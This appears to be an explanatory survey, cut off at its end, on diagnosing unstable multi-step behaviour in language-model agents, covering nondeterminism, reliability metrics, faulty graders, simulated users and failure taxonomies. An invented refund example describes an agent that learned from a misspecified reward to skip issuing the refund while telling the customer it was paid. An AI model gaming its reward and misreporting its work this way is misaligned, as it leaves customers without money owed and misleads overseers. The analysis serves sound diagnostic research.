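# Diagnosing unstable multi-step behaviour in language-model agents: compounding errors, faulty tool calls, misread observations and misspecified rewards

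## How an agent works through a task, and where errors can enter

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and operate websites. A single task can take dozens or hundreds of actions. The same agent may finish a task on one run and fail it on the next, and it may fail more often as tasks grow longer.

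Such instability is easier to notice than to explain. A wrong refund or a broken program may come from a badly formed request to software, a result the agent misread, a small mistake thirty actions earlier, or a habit the agent acquired in training. These causes can look alike from the outside, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens during a run.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a text containing general instructions, a list of tools and their arguments, a description of the working environment, and the user's request. This text, called the context, is the model's only input when it chooses its next action. The model then produces either a message to the user, which hands control back, or a tool call. If it produces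 a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its result to the context, and sends the longer context to the model again.

A tool call is a structured request to outside software, with a tool name and arguments. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model calls a tool named "shell" with two arguments, a command that prints the file and the folder in which to run it. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text, called the observation, to the context under the same identifier as the call. The model relies only on the context and what it learned in training, so if a call goes wrong without an error message, the context may contain no sign of the failure.

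One action together with the observation that comes back makes a step. The full record of a run, with every message, action and observation in order, is its trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a formula. If C₁ is the opening context, Gₖ the text that the model generates at step k, and Rₖ the environment's response, then a run of K steps has the trajectory

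C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where ⊕ joins one piece of text to the next. The context for step k + 1 is everything up to and including Rₖ. The model's own output therefore comes back to it as input, and a false statement from step 3 still stands in the context at step 30, next to the genuine observations.

The formula holds only for harnesses that never delete anything. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle at once, and a long run can fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the earlier items with a shorter list. If the shorter list omits a detail, the agent has to look it up again or work without it.

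A trajectory can also mislead readers about what the agent achieved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Errors can enter at any point in the loop. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 trajectories from four kinds of environment and traced failures to the stages where they arose. In one case, a shell command fails for lack of permission, but the agent overlooks the error and then issues commands that depend on a change that was never made. In another, a web page loads slowly behind a pop-up, and the agent acts as if it had reached one person's profile while the browser still shows someone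 else's.

### Why two identical runs can differ

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. At any temperature above zero, two runs from the same context can draw different tokens, and over a long text they almost certainly will.

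Identical runs often produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

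The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which its chips add numbers. The server's load can therefore change the last digits of the logits, which is enough to swap two tokens that are almost level. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such swap. In one answer "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another answer to the same question "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

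Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the way a chip schedules its parallel threads, but Thinking Machines found evidence against this. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result each time, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical once the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same pattern in a small model. Processing each text alone a second time changed no token choices, but processing it in a batch of 32 changed 62 of 32,640. In all 62 cases, the two leading logits were within 0.05 of each other.

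That is a rate of 0.19%, but an agent may write thousands of tokens, and each changed token becomes part of the context for all later ones. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs of coding agents on software-repair tasks. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0, and lowering the temperature to zero only delayed this to token 56.

In one pair of their runs, both at temperature zero, the model tried to fix a fault in Django, a widely used web framework. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run then searched inside a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.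 One pair of runs cannot establish that the wording at token 94 decided the result. Testing that would require many restarts from that point with each wording, to see how often each one leads to success.

The environment also varies from one run to the next. Tools may time out or return different results, and a customer may phrase the same request differently.

### How training shapes an agent

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and many then train it further as an agent by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each run a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the behaviour in high-scoring runs becomes likelier. In a basic version of the method, each run pushes the parameters in the direction

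R · Σₖ ∇ log p(Gₖ | Cₖ)

where Cₖ is the context at step k, p(Gₖ | Cₖ) is the probability that the model gave to its own output there, and R is the run's reward, usually measured against the average of similar runs. The same R multiplies every step. If a run scores well in spite of a careless action at step 4, training makes the careless action likelier along with the good ones. Over many runs such accidents tend to cancel out, unless the careless action is itself part of what earns the high score.

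Rounding can disturb training too. The software that generates the runs and the software that computes the adjustments often do their arithmetic differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same action. Thinking Machines describes an experiment on mathematics problems in which the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly with a correction or when the two pieces of software produced identical numbers.

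### An invented example: the late order

The following case is invented. A customer writes to an online shop that an order came late and asks for money back. The shop's support agent has tools for looking up customers, orders, deliveries and policies, for arithmetic, and for issuing refunds. Messages to the customer count as actions as well. A good run might take ten steps:

| Step | Action | Observation |
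|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the customer by e-mail address | Customer number 77 |
| 2 | List the customer's orders | Orders 1038 and 1041 |
| 3 | Read order 1041, the one in the complaint | Goods €80, shipping €8, promised for 3 March |
| 4 | Read the delivery record | Dispatched 4 March, delivered 12 March |
| 5 | Read the refund policy | Over five days late: shipping fee plus 10% of the goods |
| 6 | Compute the refund | 8 + 0.10 × 80 = €16 |
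| 7 | Offer €16 and ask for confirmation | The customer agrees |
| 8 | Issue the refund | Refund accepted |
| 9 | Read order 1041 again | Refund of €16 on record |
| 10 | Write to the customer | The conversation ends |

At step 8 the tool call might look like this:

`{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "1041", "amount": 16.00}}`

The agent could make a faulty call by entering the customer number, 77, as the order number. The tool would then return an error or, if an order 77 exists, refund a stranger. The agent could also misread a record, taking the dispatch date at step 4 for the delivery date, and so conclude that the parcel was only one day late and refuse the refund. An early error could carry through the rest of the run. If the agent opens order 1038 at step 3, and that order also arrived late, the agent could then read, compute and pay out correctly for the wrong order.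 The fault could also come from training. Suppose the developers rewarded the agent for the customer's rating at the end of the chat, and a promised refund earned the same rating as a real one. The agent may then have learned to skip step 8 and just write that the money is on its way. This would be a case of reward misspecification, in which unwanted behaviour earns the highest reward.

More than one of these descriptions can fit a single run. The agent may have opened the wrong order because it misread the list at step 2, and a habit from training may have caused a faulty call. The final message is a poor guide to what happened. An agent can send the customer the same friendly confirmation whether it paid out on the wrong order or paid nothing, but the shop's database would show the difference.

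### τ-bench

Many studies of unreliable agents use τ-bench, a test that resembles this shop and measures success mainly by the database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses, a retailer with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a database, a written policy and a fixed set of tools (15 for the retailer and 13 for the airline). A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The tools check some policy rules and return an error message if the agent breaks them. The agent has to apply other rules unaided, such as the airline's baggage allowances, and a mistake there can go through without an error message.

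In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The agent may conduct the conversation and look up information however it likes. To succeed, it must make exactly one change to the database, returning the bottle with the refund going to the right payment card, and its messages must contain the two amounts the customer asked about. The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still score 1 if it breaks the policy by issuing the return without first asking the customer to confirm.

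They also ran tasks repeatedly and introduced pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed. The tools behave identically every time, so the variation comes from the two language models. In the main experiments the agent ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at temperature 1.0, so two runs of one task could diverge at the customer's first sentence, before the agent had done anything. The runs are long enough for early slips to matter. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 failed retail runs by GPT-4o and found a median of 36 steps.

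*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) extended the benchmark with a telecommunications setting in which the customer also has tools and the agent must guide the customer through using them. *𝜏³-Bench*, released in 2026 by Sierra, the company behind the series, added spoken conversations and a bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents. It also corrected faults in the older tasks, some of which had wrong expected actions. The Princeton leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks and drops the rest for defects such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions, and solutions that the airline's own policy forbids. Some of the failures in older airline results may therefore reflect defective tasks rather than agent errors.

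## How to measure instability and rule out causes outside the agent

Most papers on agents report the share of tasks the agent solved in one run of each. That score cannot show whether the agent is unstable. Suppose two agents both score 60% on a benchmark. The steady agent solves the same 60% of the tasks every time and fails the rest, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task. A company could rely on the steady agent by giving it only the tasks it solves, but no choice of tasks would make the erratic agent reliable.

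### Measures of repeated success

Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds on a particular task in one run. If the runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, whereas pass@k is the probability that at least one does. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks. Pass@k is useful when someone can try repeatedly and recognise a good result, as a programmer with a set of tests can. Pass^k suits work such as handling refunds, where every customer expects correct treatment the first time.

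The steady agent's pass@8 and pass^8 are both 60%. The erratic agent has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.4⁸ = 99.9% and a pass^8 of 0.6⁸ = 1.7%. Both metrics have to be calculated for each task and then averaged, because raising the overall 60% to the eighth power would wrongly give the steady agent a pass^8 of 1.7% too.

In practice p is unknown, and researchers estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. With c successes in n runs of a task, the standard estimate of pass^k is

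C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). After three successes in five runs, three of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.30. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.36. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut comes out too high on average. For a task with a true success probability of 0.6, the shortcut applied to five runs averages 0.41, while the correct value is 0.36.

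Pass^k falls both when an agent is erratic and when it is simply weak. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure meant to isolate the erratic part:

outcome consistency = the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the chances are even. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score is hard to interpret without the success rate. The score is also too high on average when there are few runs, because their outcomes can all match by chance. With five runs per task, as Rabanser and colleagues used, the erratic agent would score 0.23 on average instead of 0.04.

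### Variance between tasks and within them

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and pick a task and a run of it at random. The variance of the outcome then has two parts:

Var(outcome) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p), the variance between tasks, measures how much the success probability p differs from one task to another. It would remain even if the agent behaved identically on every run. E[p(1 − p)], the variance within tasks, is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. It measures how much the outcome changes between runs of the same task, and only this part is instability. Outcome consistency is this within-task variance on another scale, 1 − 4 × E[p(1 − p)].

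| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |
| Variance between tasks | 0.24 | 0 |
| Variance within tasks | 0 | 0.24 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The split also determines how precisely an evaluation measures average success. With M tasks and n runs of each, the variance of the average is

(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / n) / M

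Running each task more times reduces only the part of the uncertainty in the mean success rate that comes from instability, so extra runs cannot make up for having too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 0.073 for the mean success rate. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

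Variance within tasks can come from the simulated customer, the environment or the grader as well as from the agent. A fault that never changes can instead look like a stable lack of ability. For example, if the answer key for a task is wrong, a good agent will fail the task every time.

### What repeated runs have shown

Bjarnason and colleagues, who traced the two diverging Django runs, tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, for a total of 60,000 runs. The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

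That spread understates the instability on individual tasks. In one of the harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points between runs. But in a typical set of five runs, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5), so it had both successes and failures on 37.4% of tasks. The overall score was steady because these variations largely cancelled out across the 500 tasks.

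Setting the temperature to zero did not fix this. In the other harness, it cut DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation stayed at 1.0 point. The median first difference between two runs fell within the first 1% of the trajectory. Pairs of runs that both succeed also diverge early, so the first difference is a poor clue to the cause of a failure.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. The usual formula for the number of runs per agent is approximately

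n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the overall score from run to run and δ is the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, a difference of two points requires nine runs of the benchmark per agent, and a difference of one point requires 36.

To find out whether newer models are more reliable, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 clean airline tasks of τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They ran each model five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Twelve metrics covered four properties: consistency across runs, robustness to rewording and technical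 faults, how well an agent's stated confidence matched its success, and how often and how severely it broke rules.

Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained modest even in the newest models. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to large models having more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that a weak model that fails the same tasks every time earns a high consistency score under the formula. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness per benchmark, and they note that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that maximise accuracy.

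In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) measured instability on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that scripts grade against experts' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five runs on 87 tasks. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. The variance of its scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so differences between runs of the same task accounted for 22% of the total. The instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.350 for tasks that moved between failing, partial and passing scores. An investigation can therefore start with the tasks that moved.

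The share of tasks that moved between those score bands rose when the runs were repeated. In the first set of runs, 22 of the 87 tasks (25%) moved. Sediqin and colleagues then repeated 50 of the tasks five more times with the same configuration and expected about 13 to move, but 23 (46%) did. Chance would not usually produce a gap this wide, so something outside the agent may have changed between the two sets of runs.

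Their data also illustrate why a developer who edits a prompt and reruns only the failures will see an improvement even if the edit did nothing. On those of the 50 tasks where Sonnet's saved run had failed and the repeats varied, the repeats scored 0.47 higher on average, although nobody had changed the agent. Where the saved run had passed and the repeats varied, the repeats scored 0.31 lower on average. A fair test includes the successes and reruns the old version alongside the new one.

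### Wrong or changeable graders

The grader is the simplest outside cause to check, because one can save the final state of a run and grade it several times without running the agent again. Sediqin and colleagues graded each saved result five times and got the same verdict every time, so inconsistent grading did not cause the instability they measured.

Other benchmarks do worse on this test. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of the graders of six agent benchmarks, which counted a defect only if running a trial solution confirmed it. In MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, a language model judges the agent's work. The judge gave different verdicts on identical input for 72 of the 500 tasks, so an agent that gave exactly the same output each time could still appear unstable on those tasks.

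A consistent grader can still be wrong. The audit found that 27 of 82 graders in Agents' Last Exam accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. In τ²-bench, 33 of 146 tasks accepted a near miss, and on another 24 an agent that did nothing would pass the database comparison. Developers can check for such faults by giving the grader two correct solutions constructed differently, a near miss and an empty attempt.

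Graders also depend on what the tools report. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), one tool in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of clinical record-keeping, reports writing an entry when it has written nothing, and the grader accepts the report as evidence. Neither the agent's observation nor its score reveals the failure.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often benchmarks record a failure when the agent was not at fault. The study examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models had disagreed. Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these cases, the grader rejected a result that met the goal, such as a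 correct list of the five book recommendations the task asked for. In the other seven, the task was broken. The study covered only recorded failures, so it did not measure how many recorded successes were wrong.

The rate of wrong rejections differs too much between benchmarks to serve as a general correction. Dong and colleagues found five wrong rejections among 23 failures in WebArena and none among 24 in WorkArena. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, reviewers found that the graders had wrongly failed nine of 168 runs.

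A faulty grader can make an agent look unstable, depending on the fault. If the grader accepts only one of two valid solutions, an agent that alternates between them will pass on some runs and fail on others, whereas a grader that rejects every correct answer produces constant failure. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full airline set of τ-bench with the clean one. Accuracy was clearly higher on the clean set, but consistency did not reliably improve, as expected if most of the faults caused constant failure. Faulty tasks therefore cannot explain the inconsistency they observed.

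### Changing environments

Some tasks become impossible because the environment has changed or lacks something the task needs. Dong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to look up a restaurant but got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. In a different task, an agent had to report a computer's battery level, but the virtual machine had no battery information. The battery task fails on every run, but the restaurant task may succeed on days when the search engines respond normally, so its failures can look like instability in the agent.

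Before calculating instability, Sediqin and colleagues removed runs that failed for technical reasons. They identified these runs by signs such as exhausted credit, a crashed working environment or a lack of tool calls. An agent's own error may also keep it from calling any tools, so it is safer to report the results both with and without the excluded runs.

Running a known correct sequence of actions several times tests the environment and the grader together, without the model. If the sequence sometimes fails, at least some of the instability comes from outside the agent. If it always succeeds, that is weaker evidence that the environment and grader are stable, because the agent may visit pages or use tools that the correct sequence doesn't.

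### Simulated users

A run in τ-bench can also go wrong because of what the simulated customer does. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role, using the same agent throughout. The models were more cooperative, gave more information at the outset and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make the tasks easier.

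They also grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success with simulated and real customers in each group. The average gap ranged from 10 to 22 percentage points across the 16 simulators in their main comparison. Two groups of people differed by 8 points on the same measure, so the best simulator came close to the human baseline. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study of τ-bench's retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found a less uniform bias, with simulated customers making the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones.

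Those comparisons concern the agent's average success. Whether the simulator causes variation between runs has to be checked separately. *UserProxyBench* (2026) does this for the τ-bench family by scoring the simulated user independently of the agent. The score measures whether the user followed its instructions, not whether it resembled a real person. In the invented case of the late order, if the customer gave the e-mail address on four runs but refused on the fifth, against its instructions, the failure on the fifth run would be due to the simulator.

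Another approach is to run each task several times with each of several simulators. The variance within a task then splits further into variance between simulators and variance between runs with the same simulator. The second part still includes the simulator's own randomness, unless its messages are fixed in advance. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for coding agents, in which a relaxed user and a mildly hostile one pursue the same goal.

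### Randomness, ambiguity and changing plans

An instruction can also have more than one reasonable meaning. The customer whose order came late asks for "money back", which could mean the full price or some compensation. If the agent's reading of the request changes between runs and the grader accepts only one reading, the result will vary even though the agent acts sensibly each time.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried to separate this cause from others. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% on all ten. The researchers then changed one suspected cause at a time and measured pass^3:

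| Change | Model | pass^3 before | pass^3 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling removed | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
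| | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Plans based on earlier runs, added to clarified instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 38.2% | 42.4% |

Clarifying the instructions helped most consistently. Removing randomness gave mixed results, and better plans helped two of the three models. The study does not strictly rank the causes, because the test of randomness used smaller models than the other tests.

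To remove randomness, the researchers set the temperature to zero and used software that prevents the batch effects described by Thinking Machines. Even so, OpenCUA's average success rate was 25.9% and its pass^3 was only 18.0%. The two figures would have been equal if the agent and its environment had behaved identically on every run. Something other than sampling must have varied, most likely the environment.

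To clarify the instructions, the researchers rewrote each task to state what the grading script required without giving away the solution. Part of the resulting gain did not come from greater stability. GPT-5's average success also rose, from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the gap between its average success and its pass^3 shrank only from 12.2 to 10.5 points. Claude's gap shrank from 9.0 to 5.8 points, while Kimi's grew from 15.1 to 17.3. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from tasks that the agents had often failed by pursuing a reasonable goal that the grader did not accept.

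Feedback during the task helped further. When an attempt failed, a simulated user either told the agent only that it had failed or explained how the result differed from the intended one. The agent could retry up to five times in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Adding the explanation raised pass^3 from 55.7% to 63.2% for GPT-5, from 66.8% to 70.6% for Claude and from 49.6% to 63.4% for Kimi.

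Even when the instructions are clear, an agent's plans still vary between runs, and this variation comes from the agent itself. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues collected several runs of each task, had a language model compare the successes with the failures, and gave the agent a plan based on the comparison. They did this twice. GPT-5 improved in both rounds. Claude's pass^3 fell from 67.3% to 63.2% in the first round and recovered to 66.2% in the second. The researchers suspect that the drop came from Claude's preference for solving tasks with code, because code can change a computer in ways that do not appear on the screen, and the model that compared the runs may have missed those changes.

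## What a classification of failures has to separate

Once a developer has ruled out the grader, the environment and the simulated user, the cause of the remaining failures must lie in the agent. A diagnosis can then answer four different questions:

- **Entry:** at which step did the first error occur?
- **Kind:** what sort of error was it?
- **Spread:** how did it affect the later steps?
- **Tendency:** why is this agent prone to it?

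The usual explanations for unstable agents describe different aspects of a failure. Faulty tool calls and misread observations are kinds of error. Compounding is how errors build up over a run, whether or not they influence one another. A misspecified reward explains why an agent tends to behave in a certain way. Several explanations can therefore apply to a single failure, as when a bad reward makes an agent likely to misread an observation and the error then spreads through the run.

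Suppose the agent in the invented late-order case opens order 1038 instead of 1041 and refunds it. It then rereads order 1038, finds the refund on record, and tells the customer the matter is settled.

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Step 3, where the agent opens order 1038 | The trajectory |
| Kind | A misread observation: the agent took the first order on the list for the one in the complaint | The complaint and the list from step 2 |
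| Spread | Through the context: the agent used the number 1038 in its later calls, including the final check | The later calls, and a replay from step 3 with the right number |
| Tendency | Training rewarded short conversations, so the agent seldom compares orders before choosing one | Many runs, and the reward used in training |

All four answers can be true of the same refund. The refund call at step 8 contained the wrong order number, so a developer might add that the call was faulty. But the agent had been using that number since step 3, so the call repeated an earlier error.

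### Whether a repair team needs a single label

A team that repairs agents may want one label per failure because it has to assign each failure to somebody. Each failure then has one owner, and the categories' shares of failures add up to 100%, so the team can start with the largest category. Barke and colleagues built AgentRx, their scheme for classifying failed runs, on this principle. It labels each run by its critical error, however many errors the run contains.

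A single label works if everyone knows which question it answers. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined what a label leaves out. They studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, and recorded separately where the error entered, what kind it was and how it spread. They also labelled each run with MAST, a scheme that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

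One MAST label, "incorrect verification", applied to 44 of the runs. The original errors in those runs were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six garbled handovers between agents, four misread observations and two defective task descriptions. A repair team with only the label would know that the verifier had failed, but not whether it should have checked the source of a fact, checked the state of the environment or confirmed that it was working on the right task.

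A label for the original error would be more useful, but some runs need more than one. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the final failure. The second fault was in the harness in eight of those runs. Repairing only the first fault might not have prevented the failure in runs that had two.

Claude made the annotations behind these findings, and Wang, Wen and colleagues have no figure for how closely people would agree with them. They expect human checking to change some of the labels for the kind of failure. For 88 of the runs, they compared their entry step with the decisive step that human annotators had already marked. The two were at most one step apart in 52 runs. Where they differed, the entry step usually came earlier, often because the plan already contained a wrong assumption before an agent acted on it.

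To prevent the late-order failure, the team could make the order list clearer, require the agent to compare the order number with the complaint before paying, or change the training reward. The check before payment may be best because it would also catch wrong orders that arose in other ways. The team can still give the failure a single owner, but it chooses one after the diagnosis, partly based on cost.

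### The categories of AgentRx

Barke and colleagues annotated 170 failed runs by hand. They marked every error in each run, then identified the critical error, which they define as the earliest one from which the agent does not recover. They gave the critical error one of nine labels.

The runs come from four sets. One is the retail shop of τ-bench. Another is Flash, a system that diagnoses recurring incidents in cloud services. In the third, Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs specialised agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The mixed set combines runs from MAST with runs from Who&When, a collection of failures in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The table gives each label's share of the failed runs in a set:

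| Critical error | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departed from instructions or plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Invented or altered information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| Invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Misinterpreted tool output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Lacked information about the request | 33.3% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
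| Had no tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Blocked by a safety policy or access restriction | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| Could not connect to a tool | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Number of failed runs | 39 | 42 | 44 | 45 |

Converting the table's percentages into counts gives 52 runs in which misinterpreted output was the critical error and one in which an invalid call was. The percentages for the mixed set account for only 44 of its 45 runs.

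Tool calls may still be an important source of failure, because AgentRx counts a call as invalid only if the tool explicitly reports an error in the call's format. A refund on order 1038 would not count, because the tool accepts it. A format error also comes with a message that gives the agent a chance to correct the call, and an error is not critical if the agent recovers from it.

The choice of the critical step affects other categories too. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the text of all 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When and found that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Barke and colleagues drew their 44 Magentic-One runs from the same collection but labelled only nine as blocked, probably because they judged that many of the other rejected runs had already gone wrong before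 the filter stopped them.

GPT-4o produced the τ-bench runs. Barke and colleagues do not name a model in their description of the Flash and Magentic-One sets. For MAST, the source of 35 runs in the mixed set, Cemri and colleagues list GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. The frequencies therefore describe fairly old models, and newer ones may fail in different proportions.

### What agreement between annotators measures

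Barke and colleagues report an agreement of κ = 0.89. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how much more often two annotators agree than they would by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare labels. Suppose two annotators each apply a label to 10% of runs. By chance alone they would agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of runs, so an agreement of 88% gives a κ of only 0.33. If each applied the label to half the runs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88% would give a κ of 0.76. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of agents that probe computer systems for security weaknesses, reports a raw agreement of 88% and a κ of 0.71, averaged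 over its categories of root cause.

For AgentRx, three annotators labelled the same 30 runs, and κ for the three pairs ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. If those runs had the same mix of labels as the three sets they came from, chance agreement would be about 18%, and each pair would have agreed on 27 or 28 of the 30. One more disagreement would lower κ by about 0.04. The agreement is high, but the sample is small and comes from the same three sets that Barke and colleagues used to develop the categories, so agreement may be lower on unfamiliar tasks.

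Clear instructions can raise κ considerably. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, had two annotators decide which software projects belonged in their study. κ rose from 0.32 to 0.83 after the annotators discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria. A high κ means people apply the definitions in the same way, but they can still agree on a label that does not name the cause.

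### Overlapping categories in HORIZON

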